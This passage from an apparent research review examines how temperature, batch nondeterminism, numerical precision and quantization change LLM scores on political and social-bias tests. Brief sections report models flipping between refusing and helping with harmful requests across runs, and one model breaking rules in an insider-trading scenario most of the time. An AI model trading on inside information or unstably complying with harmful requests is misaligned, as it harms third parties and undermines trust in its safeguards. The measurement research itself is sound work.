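| 2 | 55% / 45% | 0.247 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

Across all runs, half of the answers are "yes" at every temperature. The variation comes almost entirely from the random draws at temperature 2 and entirely from the choice of wording at temperature 0. A researcher who uses greedy decoding with only one wording will see no variation, but another researcher who uses the other wording will get the opposite answer every time.

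The total is exactly constant here because the question has two answers and the wordings mirror each other. On a full questionnaire, lowering the temperature could raise or lower the total. It removes outlying answers, which reduces the total. But if one wording shifts the answers to many statements in the same direction, greedy decoding exaggerates all of those shifts at once, and they add up across statements in a way that independent random draws don't. The flat curves therefore apply to these four models and this test, and other tests may behave differently.

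### Why Gemma and Qwen react differently

The curves for the two Gemma models hardly changed with temperature, even near 0. The curves for the two Qwen models were much steeper and showed a clear trade-off between response entropy and prompt sensitivity.

The likely reason is the size of the gaps between the logits. If the best answer leads the runner-up by 6, the runner-up has a probability of 0.2% at temperature 1 and 5% at temperature 2, so sampling gives nearly the same answers as greedy decoding. If the lead is only 0.5, the runner-up's probability is 38% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 0.5, but greedy decoding never picks it. Gemma's answers seem closer to the first case and Qwen's to the second. Debevc and colleagues suggest that Gemma's later training made it overconfident, as if it had a low temperature built in. Overconfidence is hard to test here because political statements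 have no correct answers to compare the confidence with.

Gemma's flat curves mean that its sensitivity to wording at temperature 1 is already close to what it would be under greedy decoding, not that its scores are robust to wording.

Greedy decoding raised Qwen's prompt sensitivity on the social axis above its prompt sensitivity on the economic axis. Debevc and colleagues say this reverses the usual order at temperature 1. The usual order is unclear, though, because the residual part of prompt sensitivity was already lower on the economic axis at temperature 1.

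So setting two models to the same temperature doesn't make their answers equally random. Temperature 1 is close to greedy decoding for Gemma but far from it for Qwen.

### Results from other tests

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, found a case where temperature changed little except the spread. They asked GPT-4 to place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales from a long-running US election survey, such as a seven-point scale from government to private health insurance. They ran ten topics ten times at each of four temperatures and compared the placements with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves.

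| Temperature | Standard deviation divided by the mean | Democrats, model minus supporters | Republicans, model minus supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | -1.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.03 | -1.46 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | -1.40 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.11 | -1.40 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 placed both parties further from the centre than their supporters placed themselves, and this exaggeration changed by at most 0.11 points. These questions measure the model's predictions about the parties rather than its own views, so its answers may be more stable than its answers to the PCT.

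The same study shows again that one temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. At temperature 1, GPT-3.5's placements of the Democrats on government services had a standard deviation of 57% of their mean, while GPT-4 gave the same answer all 20 times.

In a test of social bias, a higher temperature made a model look slightly fairer. *FairGamer* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models play video game characters who offer discounts, share out points or choose whether to raid someone, and varied the class, race, age or nationality of the characters. The fairness score, calculated from decisions averaged over ten runs, is 1 when the decisions are the same for every group and falls as they differ more. Raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 increased the score by at most about 5%, with the largest change in the competitive game. Rewording the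 instructions changed it by up to 10%.

Flatter probabilities pull the average decisions for different groups together, just as they pull the personas together on the PCT, so the small improvement needn't reflect a deeper change in how equally the model treats the groups. The main experiments used a top-p of 0.7, which removes many of the less likely answers. If the temperature test kept this setting, it limited how much randomness a higher temperature could add, and the effect might have been larger without it.

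*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7 in nine models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The models role-played 1,991 Chilean adults, given only each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and faced the same 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals as that person had.

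No temperature was best on every measure. Agreement with the real people was highest for Gemma 4 12B at temperature 0, at 57.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated people's left–right positions were easiest to recover from the choices of Qwen 3 32B, also at temperature 0. But when a statistical model predicted each simulated person's later choices from their earlier ones, raw accuracy was highest for Qwen 3 14B and improvement over always guessing the more common answer was largest for Gemma 4 31B, both at temperature 0.7.

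Sampling also failed to reproduce the variety among real people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used the choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map. In all 27 combinations of model and temperature, the variance in the simulated people's positions was at most 6.2% of the human variance. A higher temperature makes each simulated person less predictable without necessarily making their views differ from one another's.

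Greedy decoding didn't stop the answers from changing with the format either. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia ran three of the models at temperature 0 and swapped the positions of the two proposals in Chilean, French and Brazilian versions of the task, which changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. They didn't repeat the swap at higher temperatures, so their results don't establish how many of the changed choices were near-ties.

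### Choosing a temperature

The case for temperature 0 is mainly practical. One run gives one answer, the text is easier to parse, and repeated runs usually agree, though not always. Greedy (temperature 0) answers also don't depend on how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which is why Debevc and colleagues used them to calculate directional agreement. However, greedy decoding loses information needed to estimate a position, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same answer.

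Temperature 1 keeps that difference and leaves the model's logits unscaled, but it adds sampling noise. For a respondent who answers at random, the economic score from a single PCT run has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 100 runs, though most models would need fewer.

Debevc and colleagues recommend temperature 1 partly because it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal", but their curves show a stronger signal at lower temperatures. If total volatility is also flat across temperatures, a single sampled run has the best signal-to-noise ratio near temperature 0. Their better argument is that reading the probabilities removes the sampling noise completely, leaving only prompt sensitivity, which is lower at temperature 1. The case for temperature 1 is therefore weaker for a study that samples one answer per wording instead of reading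 the probabilities.

A study of what users see would naturally use the provider's default temperature, but this differs between models. Jeoung and colleagues ran GPT-4 at 1, Gemini Pro at 0.9 and Llama 2 70B at 0.7. Defaults also include other settings that can matter as much as temperature. In the worked example, the recommended settings for Qwen 3 without thinking (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8) remove both extreme answers if the software applies the temperature first. The standard deviation falls from 0.77 to 0.50, while the average only moves from 1.56 to 1.57.

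For open-weight models, reading the probabilities is usually the best option. One pass gives the average, the most likely answer and the spread, and the researcher can calculate the result for any temperature later. It also takes less compute. Debevc and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours for their main experiment in 14 languages, but about 672 for the written answers in English alone. The method still misses refusals and can give a different position from written answers. When Debevc and colleagues let the models write first and read the probabilities afterwards, the most probable key matched the position stated in the text in 95% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75% for the smallest Gemma.

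Many commercial models return only text, so researchers have to sample and decide how to divide a fixed number of runs between repetitions and wordings. Suppose response entropy is 1 and prompt sensitivity is 0.25, both expressed as variances. A hundred runs of one wording give an average with a variance of 0.25 + 1/100 = 0.26, while a hundred runs with a different wording each time give (1 + 0.25)/100 = 0.0125. With a new wording for every run, the variance of the average depends only on the sum of the two, so if that sum changes as little with temperature as Debevc and colleagues found, temperature has little effect on precision.

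## Why do repeated runs with the same settings disagree?

A researcher can send a model the same question twice, with the same prompt, temperature and seed, and get two different answers. The seed controls only the random draws. Rounding errors in the arithmetic may still differ between runs, or a company that hosts the model may have changed it.

### What a seed controls

To sample a token, the engine lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. In the earlier example with the country statement, the probabilities at temperature 1 were 18%, 49%, 29% and 4%. "Disagree" therefore covers 0.18 to 0.67 and "agree" covers 0.67 to 0.96, so a draw of 0.70 gives "agree". An ordinary program generates the random numbers, and the seed sets its starting point. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026)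 points out that sampling is therefore exactly repeatable, as long as the probabilities and the sequence of draws stay the same.

Two runs with the same seed can still disagree if the random draws differ or the model's probabilities shift slightly. If a whole questionnaire shares one random number generator and the model's first answer is one token longer on the second run, every later question gets different draws. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the random numbers to each request, because a request that moves to another place in the server's queue could otherwise receive different ones. Even with the same draws, a small shift in the probabilities can change an answer. If the boundary between "disagree" and "agree" moves from 0.670 to 0.672, a draw of 0.671 gives "disagree" instead of "agree".

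At temperature 0 the engine makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect. Any disagreement between runs must have another cause.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds every result to the nearest one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

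- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers. A model with eight billion weights does billions of additions for each token, so small differences have many chances to arise.

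In ordinary use, the order of addition changes because the batch size changes. People often blame the GPU, the chip that does these calculations, because its many processors work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

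A server groups requests into batches to use the GPU efficiently, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Zhao and colleagues explain how batch size can affect a result with the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the work between two processors and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four such requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers one after another, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The rounding errors can differ, so another user's request can change the logits for this one even though no text passes between them.

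Repeated runs can disagree even when a researcher runs the model on their own computer. If they send the 62 PCT statements in batches of eight, the last batch has only six. The engine may also store its work on the shared instruction and reuse it for later statements. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether batching and reuse change the logits of Llama 3.1 8B under vLLM's default settings. The logits matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches and in only 3 of 14 comparisons with and without reuse. Most such mismatches are tiny, and many would not change the answer.

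### Near-ties

A rounding error changes a greedy answer only if the top two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued with different words.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times alongside other questions on four types of GPU. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two possible answers, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ of one answer by about

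$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, a probability of 50% changes by about 1.25 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.05.

This is another reason to score probabilities instead of single answers. Suppose two neighbouring answers to an economic PCT statement are equally likely. Moving 1.25 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes the average score by less than 0.005 compass points, while the score changes by about 0.37 if the greedy answer flips.

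### Changing the hardware and the batch size

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects matter for whole tests. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which made 12 set-ups. All the runs in this table used greedy decoding. It shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, on two maths tests:

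| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 points are less dramatic than they look, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems and 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On the other test, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Value tests are often short too. The cultural map uses ten questions, too few for errors to average out much.

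The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer. On AIME'24 in BF16, their response length for the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the set-ups, compared with about 100 to 200 for the other two models. For the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, over 90% of MATH500 responses diverged at some point in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

Numerical noise can also make runs with the same seed disagree. Yuan and colleagues sampled from Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.7 and averaged its accuracy on AIME'24 over 16 runs in each of six set-ups. The average was identical across the set-ups in FP32 but had a standard deviation of 0.71 points in BF16.

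The evidence doesn't point to a safe batch size. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch and found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and found more variation in smaller ones. Their findings differ because they measured different things.

### Do decisions change as well as words?

The most detailed evidence on changed decisions comes from refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a December 2025 study revised in October 2026, gave four models 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. A request counted as a flip if its five responses at one temperature didn't all get the same label.

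| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

About 5% to 12% of requests flipped at temperature 0, and about 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Gemma flipped least at every temperature, which fits the earlier finding that its probabilities on the PCT are more concentrated than Qwen's.

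Part of the temperature-0 figure comes from the judge. Llama gave five responses that were identical, character for character, to 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of these. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips were therefore judging errors. The number would be about 51 if the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, but requests with identical responses may not be typical. Larsen could not run this check for Gemma or Qwen 3. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the errors.

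Llama's 5.1% is more trustworthy, but a request counts as a flip if even one of its five labels differs. The rate therefore rises with the number of runs, and it doesn't mean a single run is wrong 5% of the time. On average, 98.5% of Llama's labels for a request matched the most common one at temperature 0, compared with 92.6% at temperature 1.

Repeated tests of this kind are rarer for value questions, so refusals are only a stand-in. Llama's unstable responses were concentrated in unclear cases such as requests for copyrighted text, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below Larsen's stability threshold. A model's answers to political statements on which it is nearly undecided might vary like its responses to the copyright requests. A one-step change in 5% of the 62 PCT answers would affect about three answers. If all three were economic and moved in the same direction, the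 economic score would shift by about 1.1 compass points, but the shift would usually be much smaller.

The few results on values and ratings are mixed. *GYROval* compared temperature 0 with the developers' recommended temperatures and found no significant difference on either of its cultural axes for any of 11 models. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, reports correlations mostly above 0.96 between two runs of a hosted model at temperature 0. Both results describe whole sets of answers, so individual answers could still have changed.

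*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found more variation in a scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the temperature, while three other models almost never did. Across six repeated runs of 300 trials each, results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this. Much of this variation may be chance, since six such runs with a true rate of 67% would typically span about 7 points.

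### Why long answers diverge more

An answer letter gives rounding errors one chance to change the output, while a long answer gives them a chance at every token. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of changing. The chance that an answer of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - 0.999^L$$

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, the chance of at least one change is 0.1% for a single-letter answer, 39% for 500 tokens and over 99% for 5,000 tokens. These figures are only a rough guide because the gap between the two most likely candidates varies a lot from token to token. Even a single-letter answer can be unstable if two options are almost equally likely.

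Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one change can affect everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

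*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) compared 512-token answers from Llama 3.1 8B when it handled requests one at a time and in changing batches. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most differed again almost immediately.

Repeated runs can differ in wording without expressing different positions. In Larsen's study, Llama's five responses at temperature 0 were not all identical for 233 requests, but only about 44 of these (19%) received different labels. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9 and inferred the model's value preferences from each. The preferences were more consistent on everyday moral dilemmas than on survey questions about topics such as technology, crime and politics, so political tests may need more repetition than moral ones.

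### Hosted models that change

A commercial provider can replace a model without changing its name. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, note that OpenAI warns that answers to identical requests may differ slightly over time. OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps them track changes to the system, but it promises only mostly consistent results. Users also can't control the provider's hardware or batch sizes, a limitation that *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, acknowledges in its own results. Some of the reasoning models it tested don't accept a temperature of 0.

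Timing can help distinguish a changed model from numerical noise. Noise appears even between runs a few minutes apart, while replacing the model usually causes a shift that starts on a particular date and persists. Vasilyev's design, with two identical runs a day for 30 days, could reveal such a shift, although the daily change in question order would make a small one harder to see. A study that runs each model once can't tell noise from a changed model. If another laboratory gets a different score from the same commercial model six months later, the first score may still have been correct when it was measured.

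### What deterministic inference costs

Engines can remove the numerical differences by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab calls this batch invariance. With it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. This is slower because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast methods and make the batches uniform instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while generating the answers. Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors by calculating in FP32. Their LayerCast method still stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory. *EigenAI* (2026), in which developers describe their own deterministic system, reports the lowest overhead.

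| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Batch invariance, Thinking Machines Lab | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | Up to 56% fewer tokens per second |
| Batch invariance, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Fixed batch size, Zhao and colleagues | Slower than normal, but 15% to 324% more throughput than batch invariance |
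| FP32 throughout, Yuan and colleagues | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues | 34% less memory than FP32 throughout |
| *EigenAI* | About 1.8% more delay |

These drawbacks matter most to companies with many users. A researcher who needs 62 answer letters can process one statement at a time, which keeps the batch size constant.

A setting called "deterministic" doesn't guarantee identical results either. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all their tests with Llama 3.1 8B. But with Gemma 3 4B, its results matched in only 193 or 242 of the 296 batch comparisons, depending on the method used for one part of the calculation. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some tests with Gemma. The researchers' own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but its guarantee covers only a fixed combination of model, hardware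 and software, so another laboratory with a different GPU could get different logits.

### Repeatable but unrepresentative answers

Joshi and colleagues argue against making identical output the main goal, because a single repeatable answer hides the model's uncertainty and its rare but dangerous responses. They distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, where each answer's frequency stays about the same when the sampling is repeated, even if single answers differ, and from semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes.

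A single run with greedy decoding can be misleading even when its result is perfectly repeatable. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 50.1% and "disagree" 49.9%. A deterministic engine might return "agree" every time, while another laboratory's engine, which adds numbers in a different order, returns "disagree" every time. Neither result shows that the model is almost evenly split.

The objection is weaker against deterministic inference in general, because a deterministic engine can still sample. Run with 1,000 different seeds, it would return "agree" about half the time, and anyone with the same set-up could reproduce every answer.

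## Does quantization shift measured values?

Numerical noise changes a model's logits slightly and differently from run to run. Quantization usually changes them more, and because the change is built into the weights, averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove it. On some social bias tests, quantization changes about one answer in seven while the total score stays roughly the same. There is less evidence on political scores, and it mostly points to small changes in the average.

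### How rounding reaches the answer

In the simplest form of quantization, software divides the weights into groups and gives each group a scale of evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ values, so the distance between neighbours is

$$\text{step} = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights in the group. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. Suppose the weights in a group run from -0.75 to 0.75 and one of them is 0.23:

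| Bits | Available values | Step | Largest possible error | 0.23 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.321 |

The 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as the 8-bit step. A single unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group, because the same few values are spread over a wider range.

A layer of the model multiplies its weights by the incoming activations and adds up the products. The error in one of its outputs is therefore

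$$\Delta y = \sum_i \Delta w_i \, x_i$$

where $\Delta w_i$ is the rounding error of a weight and $x_i$ is the activation it meets. Many of these errors cancel, but an error on a weight that meets a large activation counts for more. Whatever is left passes through the later layers and ends up in the logits.

The common methods try to limit different parts of this error:

| Method | What it does | What it protects |
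|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Rounds every weight to the nearest available value | Nothing in particular |
| GPTQ | Rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error | The output of each layer |
| AWQ | Enlarges the weights that meet large activations before rounding, then reverses the enlargement | The most influential weights |
| SmoothQuant | Shrinks unusually large activations and enlarges the matching weights | The activations, when software rounds those too |
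| nf4 | Uses 16 unevenly spaced values that lie closer together near zero | The many weights close to zero |

For example, AWQ might double the weight of 0.23 to 0.46, which rounds to 0.45 on the 4-bit scale. Halving that gives 0.225, so the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. In general, doubling a weight halves its largest possible error, as long as the doubled weight doesn't widen the group's range.

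GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant all require sample text to identify which activations are large. Two people who apply the same method to the same model with different sample text will get slightly different weights, so "4-bit AWQ" doesn't fully describe a model.

### Why near-ties flip first

Quantization, like the rounding errors between runs, flips a greedy answer mainly when the top two options are nearly tied. Its errors are usually larger, so it can also flip answers when the gap between the top two logits is wider. The next table gives the chance of a flip for different gaps. It assumes that the error in the gap is normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to the quantization step. The standard deviation at 4 bits, 0.2, is an invented value.

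| Lead of the top option | Its probability | Flips at 8 bits | Flips at 4 bits | Flips at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 20% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | under 0.1% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | under 0.1% | 16% | 32% |
| 1 | 73.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

Quantizing to 8 bits can flip an answer only when the model's top options are almost exactly tied. At 4 bits, answers can flip even when the gap between options is much larger, so the number of flips depends heavily on how many questions have no clear top answer.

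### Five million answers, before and after

Hua and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, before and after quantization. The models were five sizes of Qwen 2.5, Qwen 2 7B, three Llama models and Ministral 8B. They quantized each model's weights in five ways: round-to-nearest at 8 bits, and round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant at 4 bits. They kept the activations at 16 bits. The 10 original and 50 quantized models answered about 86,000 questions from 13 bias datasets.

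For the nine datasets with fixed options, the researchers calculated the probability of every token in each option and took the option with the highest geometric mean as the model's answer. They used the geometric mean so that length alone didn't lower an option's score. This method always produces an answer, so every answer from a quantized model could be paired with one from the original model. For the other four datasets, the models wrote text with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 labelled it safe or unsafe.

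They used permutation tests to check whether quantization had changed the total scores. If quantization makes no difference, it doesn't matter which answer in a pair came from the original model. So they swapped the answers in randomly chosen pairs, recalculated the difference between the two totals, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one. By this test, 17.8% of the totals changed significantly, or 11.4% after correcting for the large number of tests. Increases and decreases in bias were about equally common.

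In comparisons where the total did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of individual answers still switched between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on a word-association test, in which the model pairs words such as "home" or "management" with "Ben" or "Julia". On FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations, 21% switched.

The 21% is less certain than the other figures because it depends on Llama Guard. In a check of 200 response pairs, a human annotator agreed with Llama Guard on 64% of the pairs it had labeled as changed and 88% of those it had labeled as unchanged. The check didn't include FMT10K.

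In written answers, most of the quantized models diverged from the original model's text within the first quarter of the response. In one example, Qwen 2.5 14B was to explain, in the role of a Malaysian, why older adults should have a limited say in policy-making. The original model disputed the premise, while a 4-bit version listed reasons for limiting their say, with some caveats.

### Uncertainty, bits and model size

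Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the option probabilities, divided by its largest possible value:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $p_k$ the probability of option $k$. The result is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all options are equally likely. Values above 0.66 were classed as high and values up to 0.33 as low. The table shows how often the chosen option changed on four of the tests. BiasLens asks the model to choose between two social groups or decline to answer, and Jigsaw asks whether a comment is toxic.

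| Test | Answers with high uncertainty | Changed: high | Changed: medium | Changed: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 22% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens, multiple choice | 29% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet | 84% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 78% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

On SocialStigmaQA, where the models were almost completely certain of every answer, fewer than 1% changed.

Entropy is only a rough guide to near-ties. On BBQ, the models gave almost no probability to the "can't tell" option. A perfect tie between the other two options, with no probability on the third, has a normalized entropy of $\ln 2/\ln 3 \approx 0.63$, which counts as medium. Many of the medium-entropy answers on BBQ were therefore probably near-ties between the two people in the scene, which may be why 12% of them changed.

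The researchers also tested whether uncertainty causes the flips. They retrained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on half of 5,322 BBQ questions and kept the other half for testing. One version learned to prefer the "can't tell" answer and became more certain, while another learned to spread its probability more evenly. After 4-bit rounding, flips were more common in the less certain version. This supports a causal link, although the retraining may have changed more than the model's uncertainty.

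The number of bits mattered more than the method. At 8 bits, about 2% of the total scores changed significantly. At 4 bits, it was 9% for GPTQ, 11% for AWQ, 12% for round-to-nearest and 13% for SmoothQuant. This study didn't test SmoothQuant fairly, because the method is designed to make activations easier to round and the activations stayed at 16 bits. It probably made the weights harder to round with no benefit.

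Larger models were not reliably more stable. Only 2% of the totals changed for Qwen 2 7B, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B, and the five sizes of Qwen 2.5 showed no steady trend. Quantization could also change model rankings. On FMT10K, Qwen 2.5 3B went from fifth least biased to least biased after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization.

### How flips disappear in a total

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the original model gives a biased answer to 400 of them. After quantization, 65 of these answers become unbiased and 65 previously unbiased answers become biased. Quantization has changed 13% of the answers, but a permutation test on the total number of biased answers would not detect these changes, because the total is still 400.

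The flips needn't cancel within every group. If 100 of the items are about one social group, the same 130 flips could be distributed like this:

| Items | Become biased | Become unbiased | Net change in biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about the group | 15 | 2 | +13 (up 13 percentage points) |
| 900 others | 50 | 63 | -13 (down 1.4 points) |
| All 1,000 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

A large shift in a small group can also be due to chance. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, 130 flips produce a net change with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{130} \approx 11$ answers, or 1.1 percentage points on a 1,000-item test. For a group of 64 items, of which 16 flip, the standard deviation is 4 answers, or 6.25 percentage points.

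The most striking figures in Hua and colleagues' study come from two different models. On BBQ, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 14B with GPTQ, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in Qwen 2.5 0.5B with 4-bit round-to-nearest. The paper's introduction describes these changes as a range within the same model, but its detailed results attribute them to these two models.

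The fall was measured on 64 questions, so it is a net change of nine answers. About a quarter of the answers to these questions flipped across the quantized versions of that model, and chance alone would typically give a net change of about four. A net change of nine is not far outside what chance would produce, given that this result was picked from many groups and 50 quantized models.

The rise for men is much harder to explain by chance, since it is based on 732 questions and has a 95% interval from 15.4 to 22.1 points. But biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points, in the same quantized model, so it seems to have become more biased in questions about either gender rather than against men in particular. Averaged over all 50 quantized models, biased answers fell by only 1.1 points for short people and rose by only 1.6 for men.

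### More bias or less competence?

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and two DeepSeek reasoning models built on Llama and Qwen. They ran each model in its original form and at seven quantization settings: AWQ with 3, 4 and 8 bits, GPTQ with 4 and 8 bits, and SmoothQuant with 4-bit or 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

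Their results depended on how they read the answers. For RedditBias, the researchers compared the probabilities of paired sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. As on StereoSet, a score of 50 means no preference for the stereotype. With 3-bit AWQ, the score fell from 73.4 to 66.7 for Llama and from 72.2 to 61.7 for the DeepSeek model built on it. At 4 bits, neither AWQ nor GPTQ changed the score significantly for any of the four models.

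Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the quantized models gave lower probabilities to both sentences in the pair. They conclude that the scores moved towards 50 because the models had become less certain, not less biased. A high temperature has a similar effect on PCT scores.

When the models wrote out their reasoning and then chose an answer, bias often rose. For BBQ questions that leave out the necessary information, the score is

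$$100 \times \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{anti-stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{stereotyped}} + n_{\text{anti-stereotyped}} + n_{\text{can't tell}}}$$

where each $n$ is a number of answers. The table sets this score for Llama beside its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with 57 subjects, and the share of BBQ questions to which it gave no usable answer.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ bias score | MMLU accuracy | BBQ answers missing |
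|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 63.1% | 1.6% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 5.7 | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.0 | 64.8% | 2.4% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 13.0 | 42.6% | 21.9% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.3 | 58.5% | 2.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 2.3 | 47.5% | 15.5% |

With 3-bit AWQ, the bias score more than tripled, but the model also lost a third of its accuracy on MMLU. With 4-bit AWQ, the bias score nearly doubled while accuracy rose slightly, so a general loss of ability can't explain that increase. SmoothQuant reduced accuracy almost as much as 3-bit AWQ did, but the bias score fell.

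A more specific loss of ability could still explain much of the increase. The bias score is the product of two things:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times e \times (2q - 1)$$

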